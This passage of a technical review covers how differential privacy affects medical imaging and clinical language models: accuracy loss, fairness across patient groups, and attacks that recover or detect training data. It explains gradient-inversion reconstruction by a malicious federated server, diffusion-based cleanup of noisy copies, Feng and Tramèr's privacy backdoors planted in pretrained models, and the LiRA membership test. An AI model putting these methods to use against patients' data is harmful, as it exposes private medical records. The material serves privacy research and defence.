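The speech and dermoscopy figures are those that Mohammadi and colleagues report. They attribute the larger losses in these fields to smaller datasets and more varied inputs. The X-ray and CT figures come from Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. (The review gives the last CT figure as 92.0%, but the original table has 92.6%.)

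The X-ray model started from a network pretrained on 210,652 X-rays taken elsewhere, then trained on 153,502 images from the university hospital in Aachen. The CT model had no pretraining and learned from 975 scans from a Munich hospital. Both models did well at ε near 8. At ε = 0.29, the strictest setting, the X-ray model's AUC fell by 6.6 points to 83.1%, and the CT model's fell by 12.9 points to 86.8%.

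At ε = 8, the CT model's loss was not statistically significant, but the test set of about 325 scans was too small to detect small differences between the two CT models.

The guarantees also differ. The X-ray budget protects a single image, but the dataset contains about four images per patient. At ε = 7.9 per image, the simple conversion from the first section gives an average patient an ε of about 34 and a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. A direct calculation for whole patients would probably give a better figure. The CT budget protects whole patients, but its δ of 0.001 is much too high, at about one divided by the number of training scans.

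### Where the accuracy goes

Models trained on small datasets lose the most accuracy because the noise added during training does not shrink with the number of patients. Suppose two hospitals use the same noise multiplier, number of steps and share of their data in each batch, so they reach the same ε for a given δ. One has 100,000 patients and uses batches of 1,000, while the other has 1,000 patients and uses batches of 10. Both add the same amount of noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Dividing by the batch size then leaves the smaller hospital with a hundred times more noise in its average gradient, though the pattern its model has to learn is no stronger.

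The small hospital could use larger batches, but each patient's data would then appear in a larger share of them, and the patient would lose more privacy at every step. The CT model sampled nearly a third of the scans at each step, whereas the X-ray model sampled about one image in 1,200. The CT model would therefore need far more noise than the X-ray model to stay within the same ε over the same number of steps.

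The same problem affects rare conditions within a single dataset. If 1% of patients have a condition, a batch of 128 contains about one case, and the noise can easily hide that case's clipped gradient. Developers often give rare cases more weight during training, which makes their gradients larger, but clipping shrinks those gradients and cancels much of the extra weight.

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) found that private training reduced accuracy more for a rare outcome than for a more evenly split one. They trained simple models on intensive care records to predict which patients would die in intensive care, the rare outcome, and which would stay longer than three days. At ε = 3.54, the AUC for deaths fell from 0.82 to 0.60, while the AUC for long stays fell from 0.69 to 0.60. They also estimated how much each training patient's record helped or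 harmed predictions for other patients. Without private training, the records of patients who had died helped most with predicting deaths. With private training, those records lost nearly all their influence, and survivors' records helped most.

Part of the loss comes from giving up useful techniques. Developers avoid batch normalization because it lets one patient's scan affect every other patient's gradient in the batch, so clipping each gradient separately would not limit that patient's influence. They also tend to drop data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by rotating or flipping images. In the 2024 study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used augmentation for the ordinary X-ray model but found that it made the private one worse.

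### Starting from a model that already reads X-rays

Pretraining recovers more of the lost accuracy than any other change in these studies. A pretrained network already recognizes useful patterns, so private training only has to make small adjustments instead of using the privacy budget to learn everything from noisy gradients.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested which kind of pretraining helps most. They trained the same network on five chest X-ray datasets with 591,884 images in total, without privacy and at four budgets from ε ≤ 1 to ε ≤ 9. The task was to predict four conditions and a fifth label for X-rays with no finding. They compared five starting points:

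- random parameters, with no pretraining
- labelled photographs of everyday subjects, from the ImageNet collection
- 1.7 billion unlabelled web images, used to train a model called DINOv3
- 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, in a dataset called MIMIC-CXR
- the same Boston X-rays, with differential privacy during pretraining as well

The table gives AUC in percent, averaged over the five datasets except in the third column. "Lowest group" is whichever of the two sexes and three age bands had the lowest AUC.

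| Starting point | Non-private | ε ≤ 1 | Smallest dataset, ε ≤ 1 | Lowest group, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Labelled photographs | 84.6 | 66.8 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| Unlabelled web images | 85.7 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Chest X-rays, private | 84.4 | 77.2 | 85.4 | 69.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 90.5 | 78.2 |

When models were trained without differential privacy, the choice among the four kinds of pretraining hardly mattered. With private training at ε ≤ 1, a model pretrained on X-rays scored 15.3 points higher than one pretrained on labelled photographs. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the gap was 31.1 points. In private training, switching from photographs to X-rays improved the AUC 2.4 to 3.7 times as much as switching from labelled photographs to unlabelled web images. The network that started from random parameters performed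 close to chance at every privacy budget.

Training fewer parameters helped too. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained network and trains a small set of added parameters, which reduces the total noise. LoRA beat training the whole network in 11 of 12 comparisons. Combined with X-ray pretraining at ε ≤ 1, it came within 1.8 points of the non-private result on one dataset and 2.5 points on another. These losses were about half those from training the whole network.

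These results also explain some of the large accuracy losses in earlier work. In 2020, Suriyakumar and colleagues took a network pretrained on photographs and trained it privately on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84. It still fell to 0.51 with so little noise that ε was about 174,000, so the strict budget cannot have been the only problem. The 2026 study used the same collection, but with five labels instead of fourteen. At ε ≤ 1, its models reached 59.2% after pretraining on photographs and 73.7% after pretraining on X-rays.

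The comparison somewhat favours the X-ray start. Those networks had already learned to predict the same five labels, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained them privately at half the learning rate of the others. Seven of the 100 private runs performed best after a single pass through the local data, and all seven had started from X-rays. On the smallest dataset, the model had used an ε of only 0.2 when it reached its best version. The privacy guarantee is still that of the full run, because the developers picked the best version after training ended. Most of such a model's skill comes from the Boston patients. A hospital in this position should first check how well the pretrained model performs with no local training, since that would expose none of its own patients.

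The advantage of X-ray pretraining also depends on how similar the patients are. When the researchers tested models on data from a hospital left out of training, X-ray pretraining led on four of the five datasets at ε ≤ 1. The exception was the Aachen collection, where models pretrained on labelled photographs scored 67.4% and those pretrained on X-rays scored 66.2%. The Aachen X-rays come mainly from intensive care, while the Boston X-rays come from an emergency department.

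### The patients in the pretraining data

A stated ε usually covers only the last stage of training and treats the pretraining data as public. This is easier to defend for photographs of everyday subjects than for X-rays of patients. In the 2024 study, the budget of ε = 7.9 protected the people X-rayed in Aachen, but not the people whose 210,652 X-rays were used for pretraining. The finished model could also leak information about that second group.

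Pretraining privately removes this objection but lowers performance. In the 2026 study, private pretraining protected each Boston X-ray at ε = 7.93. Hospitals could then train the network on their own patients' data under a separate, stricter guarantee. The resulting models scored about 5 points below those with non-private X-ray pretraining, but they beat models pretrained on labelled photographs in all 20 private comparisons and those pretrained on web images in 18.

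That is a good result for sharing medical models between hospitals, because one institution with a large archive could do the resource-intensive private pretraining once and smaller ones could build on it. The privacy guarantee would be more convincing if it covered whole patients rather than single images. The software clipped each image's gradient separately, and the smallest dataset did not record which images belonged to the same person.

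### Medical language models

The results for text are worse. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained models to read hospital discharge summaries and assign diagnostic codes from ICD-9, a standard list used for billing and statistics. They used 44,778 training notes and the 50 most common codes. Every final model had 1 billion parameters, and they compared three private methods:

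- direct training with DP-SGD
- training on synthetic notes written by a larger, privately trained model
- distillation, in which one large private model writes synthetic notes, another scores them for each code, and the small model learns to imitate the scores

The scores here are micro-F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share of true codes the model finds. Ordinary training scored 0.52. At ε = 6, distillation scored 0.33, direct training 0.30 and synthetic notes 0.22. At ε = 2, direct training did best, at 0.26, because distillation must split its privacy budget between two large models.

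The distilled model got about 11 of the 50 yes-or-no coding decisions wrong on each note, compared with 5 for the ordinary model. A typical note has only four or five codes, so 11 errors would leave a human coder with a lot to correct. Private models also did worse on the less frequent of these 50 common codes.

Dufour and Duncan's attack on the ordinary model barely worked, with an AUC of only 0.57 (0.5 is chance), yet private training to stop it reduced performance by more than a third. A stronger attack might have done better. The results for every method are also limited because the models read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 17% of an average note, and each result comes from a single training run.

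Conversation is harder to score than coding, and some measures can hide what a private model has failed to learn. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) adapted an 8-billion-parameter chatbot to medical conversations in two stages. The model first learned to imitate doctors' replies and then to prefer them to weaker replies written by another model. Bhujel applied DP-SGD wherever training used the conversations, with total privacy budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 7.

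The privacy budget hardly affected the score for word overlap with doctors' replies, which ranged from 0.146 to 0.156, compared with 0.163 for the ordinary model trained to imitate doctors. But a panel of three other language models rated the ε = 7 chatbot above that model. Bhujel concludes that private training keeps most of the usefulness.

The results are less favourable on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". The original chatbot scored 55% by answering "yes" to almost everything. Ordinary training on the conversations raised the score to 64%, and the model then correctly answered about half of the questions whose answer was "no". The private models scored between 53% and 55% and correctly answered at most 13% of those questions. Bhujel attributes their tendency to answer "yes" to the noise. Since the original chatbot had the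 same tendency, a simpler explanation is that private training taught the models how doctors write but little of what helped the ordinary model answer these questions.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between fluency and knowledge in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, then had it write articles on the same topics and checked each claim. On AI topics, which were mostly new to the model, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before this additional training, 32.9% were correct. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles.

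The private models filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements. The private model often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who relied on that score would miss the problem. A private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data, and under strict privacy budgets even the highest frequencies tested were not enough. The study used encyclopaedia articles, but the finding is worrying for medicine, where a rare side effect may appear in only a few patients' notes. Reassuringly, private training did not noticeably damage facts the model had already learned.

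In all three experiments, the original language model had learned from its pretraining text without any privacy guarantee. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) protected that text too in *VaultGemma*, a general-purpose Google model they trained from scratch with ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training used 2,048 specialized chips and about 518,000 sequences in every step, many times the number of patient notes a hospital has.

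VaultGemma answered 11.2% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. On easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 scored 71.3%. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma's overall performance to be similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. But they detected no memorization when they prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text. The privacy guarantee is weaker for repeated material because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately toward the privacy budget.

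Private pretraining of a language model is therefore not yet feasible for hospitals, and private fine-tuning does little to improve accuracy on tasks that depend on new facts.

### Unequal losses between patients

An average can hide a large loss for one group of patients. Only five of the 74 studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed tested for this, and three of those five share a lead author. Most compared men with women or one age group with another at a single budget, and none looked at combinations such as older women. (Which patients face the greatest privacy risk is a separate question.)

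The 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues is the most detailed of these. They conclude that private training largely does not increase discrimination by age or sex. Their figures support this for sex. At ε = 0.29, the X-ray model lost 6.8 points of AUC for men and 6.2 for women.

The gap in AUC between the youngest and oldest patients widened as privacy protection got stronger. It was 3.5 points without privacy (91.6% for patients under 30 and 88.2% for those over 80), 4.2 points at ε = 7.9 and 5.2 points at ε = 0.29. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues judged fairness mainly by differences in the share of correct predictions, and on that measure the disadvantage of older patients stayed roughly constant while the youngest patients gained. Patients under 30 were the smallest group, so group size cannot explain the pattern. The researchers suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read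 because they have fewer other illnesses and can hold still and breathe in as instructed.

Difficulty may also explain which diagnoses lose the most accuracy. At ε = 7.9, the model lost 3.8 points on congestion and 1.6 on fluid around the right lung. Across the eight findings, those that the non-private model already diagnosed less accurately tended to lose more, while the number of cases made almost no difference. Eight findings are too few to be sure, and the intensive care results suggest that rarity does matter when an outcome is rare enough.

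The results on the small CT dataset were more concerning. At ε = 0.29, the share of correct predictions was 9 percentage points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for the rest, and nearly 10 points lower for the second-oldest quarter. Without private training, no age group differed by more than 2 points. These figures are averages over only three training runs, and the differences mostly shrank at looser privacy budgets.

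A private model can also appear fair because it is inaccurate for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that privacy had almost no effect on the standard measures of fairness between Black and white patients. They explain that the private models had become so inaccurate for both groups that there was little room for a gap. The standard measures missed a change in which training records influenced the predictions. Black patients' records were the most helpful for predicting deaths among other Black patients in the ordinary model, but white patients' records were the most helpful in the private one. The estimates vary widely from patient to patient, but the shift is what one would expect if clipping and noise weaken the influence of smaller groups.

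The 2026 pretraining study also shows that a narrow gap between groups can hide poor performance. At ε ≤ 1, the network that started from random parameters had the narrowest gap between age groups, 3.6 points, because it was close to guessing for all of them. Privacy slightly widened the gap for the network pretrained on X-rays, from 3.9 to 4.4 points, but that network still scored higher on its lowest-scoring group than the networks pretrained on labelled photographs or web images scored on the average patient. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lowest-scoring group's score alongside the gap. They could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because the dataset lists they used do not record either.

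### From test scores to patients

AUC is convenient for comparing models, but a clinic has to choose a threshold above which the model flags a patient. In the pretraining study, the network that started from X-rays lost about 5 points of AUC at ε ≤ 1. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the share of true findings it caught fell from 81.0% to 77.9%, and the share of negative cases it correctly cleared fell from 78.1% to 72.1%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the finding, this would mean about 3 more missed cases and 54 more false alarms. For the network that started from labelled photographs, it would mean about 12 more missed cases and 148 more false alarms.

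How much harm these errors would do depends on how the model is used. A radiologist who reads every X-ray anyway may catch most of the missed cases. If the model decides whose X-ray gets read first, a missed case could be delayed, and too many false alarms could lead staff to ignore the model. Researchers once simulated the effect on patients for doses of the blood thinner warfarin, but the imaging and text studies above measured only performance on test sets.

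The tests also have limitations. All the X-ray datasets in the 2026 study are retrospective, and some of their labels come from software that scans radiologists' reports for key phrases, so an answer scored as correct may only match the software's reading of a report. Bhujel checked the chatbot's safety with automatic rules instead of clinicians. The rules detected advice to seek urgent care in at most 5% of replies from every version, private or not, but nobody established how many of the questions called for that advice. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues write that hospitals would need to test private models on new patients in clinical use before relying on them.

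## Reconstruction attacks on models trained with very large epsilon

Strict privacy budgets reduce accuracy most in models trained on small datasets, which are common in medicine. A hospital could instead add so little noise that accuracy barely changes, and accept an ε too large to give a meaningful formal guarantee. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, with ε values of up to a trillion. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and an attack that reconstructed nearly every image under ordinary training recovered none under private training. They concluded that using no differential privacy at all on sensitive data is "negligent".

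### Three datasets and three attackers

In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), the preprint of the same study, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues say they wanted datasets with problems typical of medical data, such as few examples and rare diagnoses. RadImageNet contains more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with 165 possible labels. HAM10000 contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers sorted into 1,954 that call for immediate treatment and 8,061 that do not. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, on which the model must outline the liver and any tumours.

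The researchers trained five models per setting, with different random seeds, and averaged the results. They started every model from random parameters because they considered everyday photographs of little use for pretraining medical models and private medical archives too risky to use. A hospital with a suitable pretrained model should therefore expect smaller performance losses at low ε than this study found.

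The study compares three attackers:

- The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only needs to match it to the model's updates.
- The relaxed attacker does not have the image. This attacker has an imaginary algorithm that either reconstructs the image perfectly or fails, and must judge which of the two happened.
- The realistic attacker runs the central server in federated learning. The server can choose the model's architecture and training settings, and knows the size of the images but not what they show.

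Ziller and colleagues calculated upper bounds for the worst-case and relaxed attackers, using formulas from Hayes and colleagues and from Kaissis and colleagues. For the realistic attacker, they ran an actual attack.

| Dataset | ε | Score | Worst-case bound | Relaxed bound | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
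| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Non-private | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Non-private | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver (liver / tumour) | 1 | 42.8% / 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| | 8 | 74.7% / 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
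| | 20 | 79.1% / 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 91.2% / 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Non-private | 91.6% / 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The RadImageNet and HAM10000 scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, on which guessing scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%, no matter how rare a diagnosis is. The MSD Liver scores are Dice scores, which measure how much the model's outline overlaps the true one.

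On the skin images, the model was barely better than guessing at ε = 1 and still lost about 9 points at ε = 20. At ε = 10⁹ the loss disappeared. The liver model improved in the same way, and statistical tests found no significant difference from ordinary training on either dataset, though with five runs per setting such tests can miss small differences. On RadImageNet, a statistically significant loss of one point remained even at ε = 10¹².

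"No loss" means less for tumours than for the liver, because the ordinary model also outlined tumours badly. The improvement at ε = 10⁹ did not come from smaller noise alone, because the researchers also switched to the settings they used for ordinary training, which gave tumours more weight on MSD Liver and added flipped images on HAM10000.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the study reports no accuracy results between ε = 20 or 32 and a billion or a trillion. The loss of accuracy becomes negligible somewhere in that range, but the study does not show where. A model trained with ε in the hundreds or thousands might have been just as accurate and much easier to defend.

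### How an update can contain a scan

The attack relies on a basic property of neural networks. Suppose the first layer multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

If L is the model's error, the chain rule gives a gradient of (∂L/∂h) · xᵢ for weight wᵢ and ∂L/∂h for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the pixel value xᵢ.

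If a three-pixel image has values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and ∂L/∂h is −3, the hospital sends the server weight gradients of −0.6, −1.5 and −2.7 and a bias gradient of −3. The server recovers the image by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. It doesn't need other patients' data or a guess about what the scan shows.

Images are harder to recover from an ordinary update because it sums the gradients from many images. The malicious server in the study avoided this problem by setting the batch size to one. It also placed two extra layers in front of the normal network, so that a layer of the kind just described received the raw pixels. The rest of the network did not affect the attack.

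Hospitals have simple defences against such a server. Ziller and colleagues note that any hospital would notice the change if it checked the model it received. Even with the altered architecture in place and no differential privacy, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of RadImageNet images at a batch size of 3,328, the size used in the private accuracy runs.

### Why a little noise stops the attack

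In the HAM10000 attack at ε = 10⁹, the noise was large enough to make a picture copied into the gradient look like static. DP-SGD clips the gradient to length C and adds noise with standard deviation σC to each of its values, where σ is the noise multiplier. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so if the whole clipped gradient were a copy of that picture, a typical value would be about C/√150,528, or C/388. The noise multiplier in the attack was 0.02, which gives noise of C/50, nearly eight times the size of a typical pixel value.

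For a fixed clipping length, batch size, training length and dataset, protection depends only on the noise multiplier. When ε is very large, it is a poor guide to that protection. On HAM10000, reducing the noise multiplier by a factor of 20, from 0.40 to 0.02, raised ε from 20 to a billion. On RadImageNet, a fivefold reduction raised ε from 32 to a trillion.

The published ε of one billion is also partly a result of loose accounting. The privacy accountant that Ziller and colleagues used misses nearly all the benefit of random batches when noise is this low. With one image per batch, each skin image enters about one update per pass through the data. If the attack lasted 100 passes, as the accuracy runs did, counting only those updates gives an ε between roughly 100,000 and 200,000. That is thousands of times smaller than the published value, but still too large to guarantee anything about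 membership.

The published table lists the noise multipliers used in the attack. The accuracy runs generally used larger ones, because a different batch size needs different noise to reach the same ε. On HAM10000, for example, those runs used batches of 2,048 images. The attacker faced less noise and no mixing of images, so the normal training runs were probably harder to attack than the table implies. But no single run demonstrated both the accuracy and the resistance to attack. The two results share only a value of ε, and little can be inferred about reconstruction from an ε this large.

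### What counts as a recovered image

Ziller and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its structural similarity (SSIM) to any of the attacker's reconstructions exceeded 80%. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local patterns, and identical images score 100%. A result of 0% means that no reconstruction passed this threshold, but the updates may still have revealed something about the images.

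A less exact copy could still harm a patient. The study cites research in which the outline of a face in an MRI scan was enough to identify the person from public photographs. Such an outline might be visible in a reconstruction that scores well below 80%. The right threshold depends on what the patient would want hidden, and one similarity score cannot suit a face, a tumour and a skin lesion equally well.

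The protection also had a limit in this study. At ε = 10¹⁵, the attack recovered 39% of the MSD Liver scans with an SSIM error of at most 10%, which is stricter than the 80% threshold. It recovered none that closely at ε = 10¹² or below. The table omits ε = 10¹⁵ because the researchers chose its largest budgets from powers of 1,000 at which the attack's results still resembled random noise, so the zeros in those rows are partly a result of that choice.

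The study's privacy budgets apply to single images. Some RadImageNet patients contributed several images, and the dataset does not record which images belong to which patient, so nobody can calculate the guarantee for a whole patient. At ε = 10¹², the formal difference between per-image and per-patient guarantees hardly matters, but several similar images of one patient would give an attacker several chances to learn the same information.

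### Stronger attacks

Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical bounds. Some improvements to the attacks were already available, including in other work by the same Munich group.

The simplest way to strengthen the attack is to average reconstructions of the same image. The study scored each image by its single best reconstruction, although the same image entered training many times with fresh noise. In their companion paper on attackers who know nothing about the images, Ziller and colleagues show that averaging T noisy copies divides the variance of the noise by T. By their formula, noise with σ = 0.02 limits the expected correlation between the reconstruction and a 224 × 224 colour picture to about 13% after one update and 79% after 100. The attacking server would have to work out which updates came from the same image, but it may well manage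 that if it controls the training settings.

The companion paper's attack is also more efficient because it needs only one weight per pixel, whereas the server's extra layers in the medical study need many. Extra parameters help the defender because the clipped gradient spreads over all of them and each one receives noise.

An attacker can also clean up the noisy copy with an image generator. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* tested this attack on 5,000 pictures from each of three collections. The results depended on μ, which is larger when there is less noise. Above a μ of about 20, the cleaned-up pictures closely matched the originals. Between 20 and 5, they lost detail but kept general features, such as the kind of object or a person's apparent gender. Below 5, they resembled the originals no more than any other picture from the collection did.

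For a single update, μ is 1/σ, which puts the medical study's attack settings on the same scale. At the largest reported budgets, μ is about 19 for RadImageNet, 50 for HAM10000 and 185 for MSD Liver. The comparison is rough because the images differ and the extra layers weaken the signal, but it suggests that the 0% result for skin images and liver scans depends on the attacker not using a good image generator.

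It is unclear how good the generator has to be. One trained on everyday photographs reconstructed chest X-rays much less well than one trained on images similar to the X-rays, though its results were still reasonable when there was little noise. A determined attacker could train a generator on public X-rays. The attacker can also check which details to trust by generating several versions from the same noisy copy. Features that appear in every version probably come from the patient's image, while those that vary were probably added by the generator.

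A malicious developer may not need to see the updates. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained models so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in the parameters. Very few inputs activate each "data trap" in the altered model. When one does, the gradient writes a copy of that input into the trap's weights and shifts them so far that the trap never activates again. The copy then remains through thousands of further updates, and anyone with the finished model can read it.

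Feng and Tramèr recovered recognizable pictures from an image model and nearly complete sentences from a language model, both after ordinary fine-tuning. Under DP-SGD they tested only membership inference, and leakage came close to the theoretical limit. They conclude that loose privacy budgets are unsafe when the model's supplier is untrusted. This is a problem for hospitals because starting from a pretrained model is also the best way to limit the accuracy loss from private training. The attack assumes that the hospital retrains the whole network, and they did not test it on LoRA.

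Models trained on very small datasets are also vulnerable. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports attacks on models trained with only 10 or 40 images. Stopping a relatively weak attacker required an ε below about 6 or 7 for handwritten digits. For small colour photographs, the limit was about 15 with 10 training images and 42 with 40. The private models lost a great deal of accuracy even at fairly large values of ε. These limits are far below an ε of one billion, and a liver dataset of 131 scans is closer in size to these training sets than to RadImageNet.

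Records with only a few columns are also easier targets than scans. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025), an attack on random forests, which combine many decision trees, reconstructed tabular records more accurately than random guessing at ε = 1 and ε = 5. Beating random guessing is limited evidence of a privacy failure, because anyone who knows the general patterns in a population can do it, even for people who were never in the data. The result does show that findings about large images do not carry over to lab results or billing records.

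### What researchers can prove about large budgets

None of these later studies repeats the medical experiment, but two mathematical papers from autumn 2026 help explain when large privacy budgets can work. They set limits that apply to every attack, including those not yet invented.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows every training record except the target. They measure the budget with ρ (rho), from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which ρ ≈ 1.05 corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a record with d independent, normally distributed values, their lower bound on the attacker's squared error simplifies to

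error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d),

where 1 is the error from always guessing the average record. If ρ is a tenth of d, the error cannot fall below 82% of that. If ρ equals d, the limit is 14%, and at five times d it is close to zero.

They also show that reconstruction is possible above this point, at least for linear regression with noise added to the finished parameters. The attacker subtracts the known records' contribution from the gradient, leaving a vector that points towards the missing record. The attack began to work when ρ was about equal to d, both on artificial data and on photographs of elephants and pandas. For a 64 × 64 pixel colour picture, which has 12,288 values, that corresponds to an ε of about 13,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

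This threshold is lower when images resemble one another. If the images vary in only s independent ways and the attacker knows what those are, reconstruction becomes possible at about ρ = s. For s = 100, this corresponds to an ε of only about 170. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy from nearly the same angle, so they probably have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels.

For the skin images, the theory does not rule out an accurate reconstruction at ε = 10⁹ by an attacker with enough knowledge. A hundred updates at σ = 0.02 add up to a ρ of about 125,000, compared with 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture. That is close to the threshold even if every value were independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph of skin are strongly correlated. The theory does support Ziller and colleagues' more modest point that budgets far above 10 can still prevent accurate reconstruction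 of large, varied images.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, offer a tool for choosing such a budget. They calculate a minimum average error for any attack on DP-SGD, based on the noise multiplier and the share of data in each batch. They assume the attacker sees every noisy update and knows all the other records and what the population of images looks like. The calculation combines an upper limit on how much information training reveals about a record with an estimate of how varied the population is, made from a sample of images.

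Developers can choose to measure reconstruction error pixel by pixel, by how different two images look to a person, or within one region, such as the part of a scan that contains a tumour. They can then work backwards from an acceptable error to the noise they need. Bourne and Allison found that their bounds remained useful at some budgets above ε = 10 on images of digits, small photographs, faces and everyday objects. They did not test medical images, and their bound is an average over the population, so it gives a weaker guarantee to a patient with unusual anatomy.

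### Is training without differential privacy negligent?

The experiment supports Ziller and colleagues' conclusion in one setting, where hospitals send updates to a server that they do not control and that can change the model and the batch size. Without added noise, such a server can recover the training images. A small amount of noise blocks this attack, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy on two of the three datasets. A hospital in this position would need a good reason to leave the noise out.

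The word "negligent" covers much more than that. Many hospitals train models on their own computers, where no outsider chooses the architecture or sees an update. The companion paper also makes this point, and adds that manual checks or a short list of approved models would easily block such a server. The medical study did not compare noise with these alternatives or measure what an attacker could reconstruct from a finished model alone, which is the threat most hospitals face when they release one. The table therefore does not show that omitting differential privacy exposes any scans at these hospitals.

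Ziller and colleagues also give too much credit to the formal guarantee, writing that it seems negligent to train without "any form of formal privacy guarantee". At ε = 10⁹, both of their theoretical bounds are 100%, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The noise stopped the attack, and the same clipping and noise would have worked equally well if nobody had calculated ε. The evidence for protection at that ε is therefore a test against one kind of attack, as it would be for any informal defence. Cyffers warns that privacy measurements based only on known attacks are unlikely to stay valid as machine learning advances.

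Ziller and colleagues think membership inference has very little practical relevance, but say stricter privacy budgets are still necessary where it matters. A dataset made up of cancer patients is one such case.

The researchers are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. In the published article, they write "we explicitly warn readers to take our results as a carte blanche" for arbitrarily high budgets. A "not" is missing before "to take", as it is in the 2023 preprint, but the context makes the meaning clear. They have just explained that future attacks might do better, and they go on to say that a very high budget is preferable to no privacy at all.

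That advice is sensible as a last resort, but it is better to start with a strict privacy budget than with an ε of a billion. A hospital can then reduce the noise step by step until accuracy is acceptable, which may happen at an ε small enough for bounds on reconstruction to be meaningful. If only an enormous ε gives a usable model, the hospital should describe the noise as a precaution against known attacks and keep the model's updates from anyone it does not trust.

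## Membership attacks: average risk and the most exposed patients

Noise too weak to give a meaningful guarantee can still stop an attacker from reconstructing a scan. It may not stop membership inference, where the attacker already has a patient's record and wants to know whether a model trained on it. Researchers long measured these attacks by their average success across everyone in a dataset, and medical models often looked safe by that measure. But the average can be low even when an attacker can identify a few patients almost without error.

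### How a likelihood-ratio test works

A model can be highly confident about a record it never trained on, because some records are easy for any model. To tell whether the model trained on a particular record, the attacker needs to know how confident it would be about that record with and without training on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes the standard method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA).

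1. The attacker collects similar data and trains many "shadow models", some with the target record and some without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker converts the confidence p in the correct answer into a score, such as ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from the rest.
4. The attacker obtains the real model's score for the record and divides its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second.

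Suppose a hospital trains a model on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 1,000 patients. Anna's ECG is unusual, while Ben's resembles hundreds of others. The model's confidence is 97.3% for both, which gives a score of about 3.6. Suppose also that every bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Patient | Mean score without the record | Mean score with it | Likelihood ratio at 3.6 | Chance of detection at a 0.1% false positive rate |
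|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 4.0 | about 540,000 | 99.8% |
| Ben | 3.0 | 3.1 | about 1.2 | 0.2% |

The same score is overwhelming evidence about Anna and almost none about Ben. If 10 of the 1,000 patients are like Anna and 990 are like Ben, the attacker detects only 1.2% of them on average, even though the ten like Anna have practically no protection.

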